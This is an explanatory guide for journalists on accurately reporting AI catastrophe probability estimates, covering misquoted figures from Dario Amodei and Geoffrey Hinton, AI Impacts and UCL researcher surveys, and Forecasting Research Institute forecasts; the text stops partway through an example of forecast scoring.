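# How journalists should report AI researchers' p(doom) estimates

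## What a p(doom) figure says: the numbers of Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Hinton

P(doom) is a person's own estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. The notation comes from mathematics, where P(A) is the probability of event A. "Doom" has no agreed meaning. Some people who give a figure mean human extinction. Others mean any existential catastrophe, which includes extinction and a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, and some would also count the collapse of civilization.

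The term "p(doom)" began as shorthand among people concerned with AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used it first, in a 2009 comment on the web forum LessWrong. It reached a wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and several famous computer scientists began to warn of AI's dangers. That December, Kevin Roose introduced it to New York Times readers under the headline "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric". By September 2026 it had a mass audience. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic after one researcher at the AI company Anthropic resigned in alarm and a senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, put the risk above 10%.

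News reports often give p(doom) figures without the event, the deadline or the basis of the estimate, and sometimes add details the speaker did not give. Two of the most quoted figures, from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, illustrate these problems.

### A number for a belief

A p(doom) is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly someone believes something will happen. Insurers can base the chance of a house fire on counts of past fires, but there is no such count for AI catastrophes and no tested model that calculates the odds. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an explainer from September 2026, says there is no scientific way to determine them.

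A person who believes the risk of extinction is 10% and a person who believes it is 0.01% still have a real disagreement, and they will probably want different laws. But nobody can test their estimates in the usual way, by checking the forecaster's calibration. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance will happen. Someone who makes hundreds of forecasts about elections and prices builds up a record to check, but nobody has such a record on human extinction. Human survival to 2050 wouldn't refute a 10% estimate either, because an event with a 10% chance fails to happen nine times out of ten.

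So the reader has to judge the claim from its content, which means the number needs an event, a deadline, any condition attached to it, and the name of the person who believes it. The event alone can change the number a lot. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later headed safety at the US AI Safety Institute, has given two figures that a headline writer could call "his p(doom)". He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI being built, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within the same ten years. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about AI and extinction, quotes both.

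Both of Christiano's figures are also conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of an event if something else happens first. They cover a period that starts when somebody builds AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete, and they don't apply if nobody ever does.

The arithmetic is short. Suppose a researcher thinks that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, would bring a 20% risk of catastrophe if anyone built it, and that there is a 50% chance that someone will build it this century. The risk by that route is

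0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10, or 10%.

Catastrophe could also happen without superintelligence. If the same researcher sees a 2% risk in the half of cases where superintelligence never arrives (a weaker system might help someone make a pathogen, say), that adds 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.01, bringing the overall figure to 11%. The researcher can truthfully give a reporter either 20% or 11%. A reporter who prints the 20% without saying that it assumes superintelligence arrives nearly doubles the overall estimate. Reporters can just as easily understate the risk by using the 11% in an article about whether companies should build superintelligence, because this researcher puts the risk at 20% if it is built.

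### Amodei's 25%

In September 2025, Axios co-founder Jim VandeHei asked Amodei on stage for his p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI*, Amodei answered, "I really hate that term," and then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". The story defined p(doom) as the probability that things go wrong with AI, "specifically that it destroys humanity".

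A year later the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and runs expert panels, announced a new set of AI risk forecasts. Its announcement, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), states near the top that Amodei "has estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades". The words "next few decades" link to the Axios story.

| Wording | Event | Deadline | What is new |
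|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, as quoted by Axios | things go "really, really badly" | none | |
| Axios, explaining the term | AI "destroys humanity" | none | a specific event |
| Forecasting Research Institute | human extinction | "the next few decades" | the event, now as Amodei's own estimate, and a deadline |

The drift in meaning is easy to miss, probably because the percentage never changed. Axios was defining the term in VandeHei's question when it explained p(doom), and Amodei objected to that term before answering in other words. He arguably accepted the usual meaning by giving a number at all, but the story doesn't establish that. The institute then made Axios's definition part of Amodei's estimate and added a deadline that isn't in the story it links to. Amodei may have said something similar elsewhere, in which case the institute linked to the wrong source.

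The retelling left out the 75% chance Amodei gave to a good outcome, which is further evidence against the extinction reading. The two figures add up to 100%, so if "really, really badly" meant only extinction, Amodei would be giving no chance to a future in which people survive but AI goes badly for them, such as one under a permanent dictatorship. It seems more likely that he was dividing the future roughly in two, with extinction among the bad outcomes. We can't tell from the quotation how much of the 25% he assigned to extinction.

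The Axios explainer of September 2026 gives another version of Amodei's estimate, a 10% to 25% chance of "a catastrophic outcome". This is a range, whereas his answer on stage was a single number, and "a catastrophic outcome" is vaguer than extinction. Within twelve months, a reader could have seen his estimate described as the chance of a bad outcome, a catastrophic outcome and human extinction.

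The Forecasting Research Institute specializes in defining events precisely, and the slip appears in an introductory sentence before carefully worded forecasts. It still matters, because the sentence contrasts Amodei with the institute's expert panel, whose estimates are far lower. In its forecasts, the institute defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. Anyone who gives 25% to a very bad outcome is more worried than the panel, so part of the contrast is real, but part of it comes from comparing different events.

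Asked for his p(doom), Dario Amodei said there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" with AI and a 75% chance that they would go very well. Axios did not report a definition of "badly" or a date for the outcome. Including these details adds only a line to a story. A reporter would have to ask Amodei specifically about extinction to report his estimate of that risk.

### Hinton's 10% to 20%

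Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that underlies today's AI, and has for some years put the risk at 10% to 20%. Reports differ about which event that range refers to, about as much as they did for Amodei. *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025) covers a CBS interview in which it was the chance of AI taking over. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) gives it as the chance that AI "wipes out humanity in the coming decades". Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, a summary of a public conversation with Nicholas Thompson, gives a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years. The chance of takeover is not the same as the chance of extinction, because an AI could take control and leave people alive.

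A second problem is whose belief the range expresses. Answering questions in June 2024 at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, Hinton said the existential risk was actually more than 50%, and that he avoided saying so because other people think it is lower. The 10% to 20%, by his account, is a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know". It is therefore correct to report that Hinton's unadjusted number is above 50%, and also correct to report the familiar range. Forecasters call the higher figure an independent impression, the view a person reaches by their own reasoning, and the lower one an all-things-considered view, which allows for the chance that the people who disagree have noticed something.

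Adjusting in this way is sensible, because it is evidence when several well-informed colleagues think you are far too gloomy. But it can hide disagreement from anyone who collects the numbers afterwards. If one researcher privately thinks 60% and another 10%, they might talk, each give ground, and both end up saying 35%. A journalist who interviewed them separately would find two experts agreeing on a figure that neither reached by argument, and would miss the disagreement worth writing about. Hinton's adjustment also depends on who "everybody I know" includes.

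Reporting only one of Hinton's two figures misleads readers, whichever one it is. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes his "more than 50 percent" and properly labels it a personal estimate, but omits the 10% to 20% he prefers to give. Constantin's article and the Axios explainer give only the lower range and don't mention that Hinton's own reasoning leads to a much higher figure. A journalist with room for only one sentence can still include both: Hinton puts the risk at 10% to 20% after allowing for colleagues who are less worried, and said in 2024 that his own view was above 50%.

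Hinton has been unusually frank that such estimates have little basis. He told CNN that anybody who makes them "is really just making a wild guess", and the Axios explainer reprints that remark directly beneath the 10% to 20% figure. In the conversation with Thompson, he called the numbers "all just gut feelings". *AI教父”辛顿* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays a Business Insider report that Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight in September 2026 that 10% was a not unreasonable estimate, but that nobody really knows how to produce a sensible one.

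Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked the range that same month as "not grounded on science". Huang is right about that, and Hinton had already conceded it, but this doesn't show that the risk is small. An estimate with no firm basis can be too low as easily as too high, and on Newsnight Hinton also said it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%. In a Guardian interview that Constantin reports, Hinton replied to Huang that he had not been predicting anything specific and was pointing to a serious risk. He said nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing. The analogy explains well why a rough 10% is enough to act on, but it is weaker as a defence of the number, because the passenger presumably heard it from someone who knows enough about buses to estimate the risk.

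In the Newsnight interview, Hinton also said that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or fewer. Repeating only "10% to 20%" leaves out this change. A 10% risk over ten years is more alarming than a 10% risk over thirty, so journalists who quote an old figure should say when it was given.

On 21 October 2026, El País ran an article by Alpañés (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, whose headline quotes Hinton as saying "I think there's a 1% chance it will destroy us". He had dismissed that same figure on the BBC six weeks earlier. Hinton may have changed his mind or meant a narrower event, or the headline may have left out an "at least". Journalists should not report that Hinton has cut his estimate to 1% based on a headline alone. They should read his full answer and the question that prompted it, and ask him if it is still unclear.

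### The case against the term

Some of the sharpest criticism of p(doom) comes from people who think the danger is real. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, argues that they should drop the term because it can refer to AI killing everyone within five to ten years, or within 80 to 200, or shortly after someone builds superintelligence, and to about ten other things. These have different probabilities, which depend on different questions. For example, whether today's kind of language model can ever match human ability matters a great deal for the five-to-ten-year estimate but hardly at all for the one that assumes superintelligence.

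A reader's comment beneath the essay describes two people who both think humanity will very likely lose control to AI without dying out. One counts that as doom and says 90%, while the other counts only extinction and says 5%. They end the conversation convinced that they disagree about the facts, but they actually disagree about whether losing control would be acceptable in order to have AI.

King also argues that most people find explicit probabilities odd, as they do the idea of AI killing everyone, and that someone who meets both at once will tend to reject both. King advises naming the exact event when talking to people comfortable with probability, and using ordinary words with everyone else. The essay is labelled as complete speculation drawn from arguments on Twitter, so its claim about audiences is an impression, not a finding. Its point about ambiguity needs no study, because Amodei's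 25% is enough to show it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, dislikes the term. The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reprints his five objections. He argues that a useful figure would depend on what people do about the danger, and that people with the same number may have very different views of how things work. Forcing a vague intuition into a number may distort it, and most people lack the training in calibration to do it meaningfully. He also says people now exchange these numbers like star signs, to find out what sort of person they are talking to. Yudkowsky would rather ask what minimum policy would be enough to prevent extinction. The same post quotes Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who declined to give an interviewer a figure because he had little confidence in his answer and because the habit of demanding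 such figures on the spot makes them look more important than they are.

*If Anyone Builds It* makes a version of the first objection that bears directly on news stories. One person may give a high figure because they believe the world cannot prevent a catastrophe, and another because they believe it could but won't. If readers mistake the second belief for the first, a warning becomes a reason to give up. A journalist can tell the two apart by asking what would bring the number down.

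Other people in the same circles think the critics go too far. In the comments on the Yudkowsky post, one calls "What's your P(AI takeover)" a totally reasonable question and says it would be crazy never to give bottom-line estimates. Another can't tell whether Yudkowsky's replacement question refers to a policy that leaves a 50% chance of extinction, a 1% chance, or none. The post's own author would also keep numbers, preferably as ranges, because "probably" and "very unlikely" mean different things to different people. Numbers also sometimes expose a disagreement that words would have obscured. When the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball debated AI on the podcast Doom Debates, Tegmark's answer was above 90% and Ball's was below 0.1%. Different definitions of doom can't explain a gap that wide, and hearing the two answers makes it much easier to understand why the two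 men want different policies.

The sides are closer than the titles of their posts suggest. King favours explicit probabilities in general, and the defenders mostly want the event spelled out. They still dispute whether putting a number on something so poorly understood improves anyone's thinking, but a reporter doesn't have to settle that before an interview. The reporter can simply ask about a named event by a named year instead of asking for a p(doom). The Yudkowsky post suggests asking for two figures, one for the risk if companies build superintelligence soon with present methods and one for the risk all things considered. A commenter objects that the methods will have changed by then, so the first figure may greatly overstate the danger, and warns that people will quote it as if it were the second. Printing the condition next to the number makes that mistake harder. A researcher who,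 like Nanda, would rather not give a number can still say which outcomes seem likely and why, which is often the better quotation.

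## The claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction

In 2023, the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction became as popular as any individual's estimate. Max Tegmark made it in an essay for TIME. The technology critic Tristan Harris made it the main argument of a popular talk, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari and his co-authors told New York Times readers that "over 700 top academics" had answered a question about this risk. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin collected all three versions and warned that the claim was becoming a factoid.

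The claim comes from a real survey, but most of the people invited never answered. The organizers also asked about extinction in several ways and got different results.

### The survey of 2022

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, emailed about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 replies, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%. AI Impacts told respondents in the questionnaire's introduction that many questions involved substantial uncertainty and asked for their "current best guesses".

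AI Impacts asked most respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median, or middle answer, for "extremely bad" was 5%. Forty-eight percent of respondents gave that outcome at least 10%, and a quarter gave it 0%.

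AI Impacts also put more direct questions to small random groups. It asked 149 people for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of our species, and their median was 5%. It asked another 162 people for the probability of the same outcomes caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and their median was 10%.

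Harris mentioned humans' inability to control AI, so he was evidently using the answers of those 162 people. Tegmark could have been using either those answers or the 48% figure. Both men should have written "researchers who answered" instead of "AI researchers". Both also wrote only "extinction", although respondents were also counting outcomes in which people survive but have no power over their future. If they had used the question about AI advances in general, they could only have said that half of respondents saw a chance of 5% or more.

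Sundin's main objection is that only 162 of the 4,271 invited researchers answered the control question, which he calls a response rate of 4%. This misreads the design, because AI Impacts showed many of its questions to only a random fraction of respondents so that it could ask more questions without making the survey longer. People who never saw a question didn't decline to answer it. The small number of answers does make the result less precise, since chance alone could easily move a result of 50% by about eight points either way. Sundin is right to criticize how the New York Times essay described the respondents, though. Roughly 700 people answered some part of the survey, but only 162 answered this question, and researchers needed only a paper at one of two conferences to be invited, which doesn't make somebody a top academic.

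By May 2023 AI Impacts could list citations of the survey in the New York Times, The Economist, Vox, Bloomberg and Politico.

### The larger survey of 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 with authors from six publication venues, and this time offered most of them $50 to take part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%. The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published the final version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in October 2025.

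| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 41% to 50% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% to 50% |
| Human inability to control AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

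Grace and colleagues report that 41.2% to 51.4% of respondents answered 10% or more on the three direct questions. The 51.4% must come from the control question, the only one where the median reached 10%. So "half" was accurate for one of the four wordings. On the fourth question, the share fell to 38%, from 48% a year earlier.

In both years, people gave higher answers to the control question than to the question about extinction from AI in general. This is inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. After the 2022 survey, AI Impacts suggested that the gap might be noise, because different people answered the two questions, or that people tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one that includes it. Noise is a poor explanation for the 2023 result, because in groups that large, chance would produce a gap this big between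 the means less than one time in a hundred.

Answers to the "extremely bad" question also suggest that estimates depend on how the question is posed. Nearly every respondent answered both this question and one of the direct questions. The "extremely bad" question covers extinction and arguably other disasters too, and it assumes very capable AI, so one would expect answers at least as high. But the mean was 9%, against 14% to 19% for the direct questions. Perhaps people assign a disaster a lower probability when they have to divide 100% between it and four other outcomes. Whatever the reason, a difference of a few percentage points between two surveys may come entirely from differences in their questions.

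Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and write that their predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth". As evidence, they cite the wide spread of answers and the responses to two questions about timing. Respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but the date for every occupation was 2116, even though an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. They also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on whether they had first seen the odds of other unlikely events.

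The survey is therefore much better evidence of what researchers believe than of what will happen. Their beliefs are still worth knowing. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, notes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people used to say nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which could have reassured the public if it were true.

### Three headlines from five answers

Suppose five researchers give the chance of extinction as 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The median is 5%. The mean, or ordinary average, is

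(0 + 1 + 5 + 10 + 50) / 5 = 13.2%.

Two of the five said 10% or more. A newspaper could accurately print "Typical AI researcher puts extinction risk at 5%", "AI researchers put extinction risk at 13% on average" or "Two in five AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction". If the most worried of the five said 90% instead, the mean would rise to 21.2%, but the median and the share who said 10% or more would not change.

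The real answers are lopsided in the same way, which is why the median for the 1,321 people in the table is 5% but the mean is 16.2%. A journalist with room for only one number should usually report the median, because a few extreme answers can't change it much. But the median doesn't show how much people disagree. In 2023, one respondent in ten gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance.

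Journalists also misreport the median. When the 2023 results came out in January 2024, headlines said that researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, implying that the field had agreed on a figure. The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) did better in its text, which attributes that view to a majority of respondents and keeps the assumption that AI overtakes humans. But its headline omits the majority, and "researchers claim" makes a collection of guesses sound like a study's conclusion.

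Such headlines also leave out that 68% of respondents to the same survey thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so reporters can't divide the field into optimists and people who worry about extinction.

### Which criticisms hold up

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers to the questions, the funding and the choice of people.

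Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He said many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and objected that some required respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence, which not everyone in the field expects. This is a fair complaint about the "extremely bad" question, and journalists who quote that question have to state the assumption. But the assumption can't explain the results as a whole, since respondents gave higher answers to the three direct questions, which don't include it.

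Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the questions never specified how or when AI would cause extinction, or what it would be capable of. One version set a limit of 100 years, but van Erven is otherwise right, and this criticism should worry journalists most. Grace concedes that respondents may have put little of their probability on literal extinction. Some wrote in other disasters when they had the chance, and she accepts that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading summary. "Extinction or a similarly severe loss of power" is clumsier but describes what respondents were judging.

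Open Philanthropy funded the survey. The foundation supports effective altruism, a movement whose followers try to do as much good as possible and often rank AI among the gravest threats. AI Impacts replies that money for such surveys is easy to find, so it has little reason to please any one funder, and that much of the funding went to paying respondents to reduce bias. Neither point proves that its researchers' own views didn't influence the questions. But nobody quoted by Scientific American shows that the funding changed an answer, and anyone can read the questions and judge them. A longer article should disclose the funder, but the funding isn't a reason to throw out the data.

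The remaining criticism is about who answered the survey. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation, as she does most emails from strangers asking her to do work. She suspected that the people who replied were more junior or more eager to be heard. She also said that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences. The median respondent had worked in their area for five years, so it would be wrong to call the respondents "leading experts". But the field has grown so fast that the people who didn't reply may have been no more senior.

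People who fear AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. To reduce this bias, AI Impacts mentioned only "the future of AI progress" in its invitation. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit when extinction came up. Women replied less often than men and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. People who had studied in Asia also replied less often, and they gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower response rate would have pushed the result down.

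The best check on whether the survey drew too many worried researchers is a question about how much respondents had previously thought about smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about them a lot, the median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 9%. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", it was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This second group had no strong feelings to draw them to the survey, so the 5% median looks reliable. The mean and the share answering 10% or more are less reliable, because too many worried respondents would raise both without necessarily moving the median.

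The audience at a public event at Harvard was an extreme case of self-selection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their mean answer to an adapted version of the AI Impacts question was 50.5% before the event. The question had changed slightly and two years had passed, but people who attend an event about AI and extinction are hardly typical, even of people interested in AI.

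### "Only 3% worry about extinction"

In April 2026 Nature reported that about 3% of AI scientists named extinction as their top worry. This is compatible with the claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction, because a researcher can see that chance and still worry more about something else.

The 3% comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a team at University College London. In June and July 2024, the team invited 99,516 people who had published papers on AI and related subjects, and analysed 4,260 responses. One of the questions was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The team sorted the answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Existential risk got 3.4%.

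Nobody gave a probability. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might well name misinformation instead, because it is already doing harm, and so be counted among the other 97%. In principle, all 3,718 could put the chance at 10%. Someone who ranked extinction second would also be counted in the 97%.

The 3.4% also depends on how the team drew its categories. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, but AI Impacts' direct questions would have covered at least some of those fears. The three categories together come to at most 8.4%, and less if some answers fell into more than one. That is still a small minority, but it would be among the most common worries on the list.

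Karanam, a member of the UCL team, made this error herself in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, where she answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not". The survey shows that few researchers put extinction first, but it can't show that the rest are unconcerned. O'Donovan and colleagues also go too far when they infer that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence, since 51% of respondents in the same survey agreed that artificial general intelligence (a contested term that usually means AI with broadly human-level abilities) is inevitable.

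They have a better argument when they criticise AI Impacts for asking everyone to put a number on a catastrophe, which gives people no chance to say that they care more about something else. An open question gives them that chance, but its results depend just as much on who replies. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, and the responses it analysed amount to 4.3% of the people invited. It also warns that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to take part.

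The surveys contradict each other less than their headlines do. In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. Most AI researchers who answer surveys seem to be optimistic about AI and more worried about what people will do with it than about extinction. But many of them still think the chance of extinction, or something close to it, is far too high to ignore.

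### A majority for slowing down

On 7 November 2026, the news site Digital Journal reported on another survey in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). Sandle presents the survey as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. According to the article's summary, more than half of respondents favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems.

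Wanting a slowdown is an opinion about policy and doesn't reveal anyone's p(doom). Someone might want one because of a 1% risk of extinction, or because of jobs, and someone who fears catastrophe might oppose one because a less careful country could take the lead. But readers who see "more than half" next to a headline about catastrophic risk could easily take it for the share of researchers who expect a catastrophe. The summary leaves out who ran the survey and how many people they questioned, so another outlet shouldn't repeat the figure from the summary alone.

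In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked which pace of progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower pace while 38% chose a faster one. Opinion may well have shifted since then, but journalists can report that support for a slowdown has risen "from a third to more than half" only if both surveys put the same question to similar people.

### Writing the sentence

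A sentence that cites a survey has to say who ran it and when, whom they invited, how many answered and what the question was, and whether the figure is a median, a mean or a share. For the claim that began in 2022, a version with the newer data might be:

The research group AI Impacts invited AI researchers to take a survey in 2023, and 15% replied. It asked 1,321 of the respondents how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, and half of them put the chance at 5% or more.

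This wording is about three times as long as "half of AI researchers", and its figure is half as large. If an editor wants it shorter, the response rate can move to the next paragraph. The year should stay, because without it a reader in late 2026 will assume the respondents had seen today's AI.

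## Whom to ask: AI researchers, forecasters and AI models

Journalists' choice of source can change the p(doom) estimate they report more than a hundredfold. AI Impacts surveyed people who study or build AI, few of whom have much practice at forecasting. Journalists can also quote superforecasters, people with top records in past forecasting contests, mostly on short-range questions. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who named the superforecasters, collected experts' political and economic predictions for years, found them barely better than guesses, and later identified a small group who did much better. Since September 2026, journalists have also been able to quote forecasts by AI models.

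### A tournament and a long argument

Tetlock is president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. The tournament's 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other, and could earn money if they succeeded in persuading others.

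The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The experts disagreed even more among themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reports that a quarter of them said 12% or more and a quarter said 0.25% or less. A journalist who writes "experts say 3%" reports the median accurately but describes the view of few experts.

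These figures are easy to confuse with the tournament's results for extinction from any cause, which were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. Even the institute's research director, Ezra Karger, seems to have mixed them up in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He gives 6% and 1% for all causes together, but elsewhere in the interview he gives the same numbers, from memory, for AI alone. A reporter who quoted his figures for AI alone would double the experts' estimate.

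In April and May 2023 the institute ran a follow-up with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The worried group was eleven specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in effective altruism. The sceptical group was nine superforecasters and two specialists. Over eight weeks they read, made forecasts and argued online and by video call. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical worried participant 31. They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

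The Forecasting Research Institute found that each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100 (the sceptics gave this 90% and the worried group 88%), but they disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

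The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The worried group put it at 40%. A headline such as "Top forecasters dismiss AI risk" would therefore misrepresent the sceptics, who thought disaster fairly likely but a long way off. The institute picked the participants for their disagreement, so neither 20% nor 0.12% can be taken as the view of experts or superforecasters in general.

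### The expert panel of 2026

Both studies predate most of today's AI, so they belong in a story as history. The Forecasting Research Institute tracks current opinion with a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters, whose answers it compares with the public's. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of a round held between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute asked for the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

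It also asked panelists to assume different speeds of progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or beat the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The last row of the table gives the institute's AI-generated forecasts, made on 10 September, for a similar event.

| Median probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing about a tenth of humanity or more | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
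|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, assuming slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, with no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, assuming rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, with no scenario | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

A journalist could take 2%, 5% or 10% from the last column and attribute any of them to the same experts in the same survey. The 2% and the 10% are conditional probabilities, so they mean little without their scenarios.

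None of these is an estimate of extinction. An event that killed a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, would leave more than seven billion alive. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave 2.13% to an AI catastrophe of this size by 2100, more than five times their figure for extinction. The estimates also exclude cases where an AI takes control without killing many people, although plenty of researchers would call that outcome doom.

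The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster by 2050, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave the highest estimate, with a median of 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Superforecasters have a reputation for being relaxed about AI because reporters usually quote their estimates for extinction instead.

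The word "catastrophe" can hide such differences. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2026 study of 272 experts, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% for each of 18 of the 24 AI risks it covered. Those figures are not directly comparable with the panel's 0.3% by the same year, because in the MIT study a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms, and its figures are means, not medians.

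### Asking the machines

The institute gets its AI-generated forecasts from four leading models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Each searches the web and submits a probability with a short explanation, and the institute publishes the median. The median for 2050 was 6%, but the individual forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). Reporting only that "AI sees a 6% chance of catastrophe" would hide this fivefold difference.

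The models also have access to the human estimates, since they presumably learned about the p(doom) debate in training and can look up the latest surveys before answering. A model median close to an expert's number is therefore weak confirmation at best.

The forecasts also change, and the Forecasting Research Institute reruns them every week, according to its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports a chance of "less than 5 per cent" by 2050, not 6%. Both figures may have been right at the time, so a story that uses either should give the date of the forecast.

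### Are the numbers worth anything?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore all such estimates. One reason is that AI extinction has no good reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases. People have proposed the industrial revolution and the extinction of animal species, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that neither is evidence of whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

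A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded a giant asteroid hitting the Earth, but scientists have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often a large one should come. AI has no such tested theory, so forecasters have to rely on judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a good forecasting record in one area is little evidence of skill in a very different one. If someone with a superb record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe it.

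Scoring can't easily settle who is right, either. A common method takes the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and squares it. Lower scores are better. Suppose one person gives extinction by 2100 a 1% chance, another gives it 10%, and humanity survives:

1% forecast: (0.01 − 0)² = 0.0001

10% forecast: (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01

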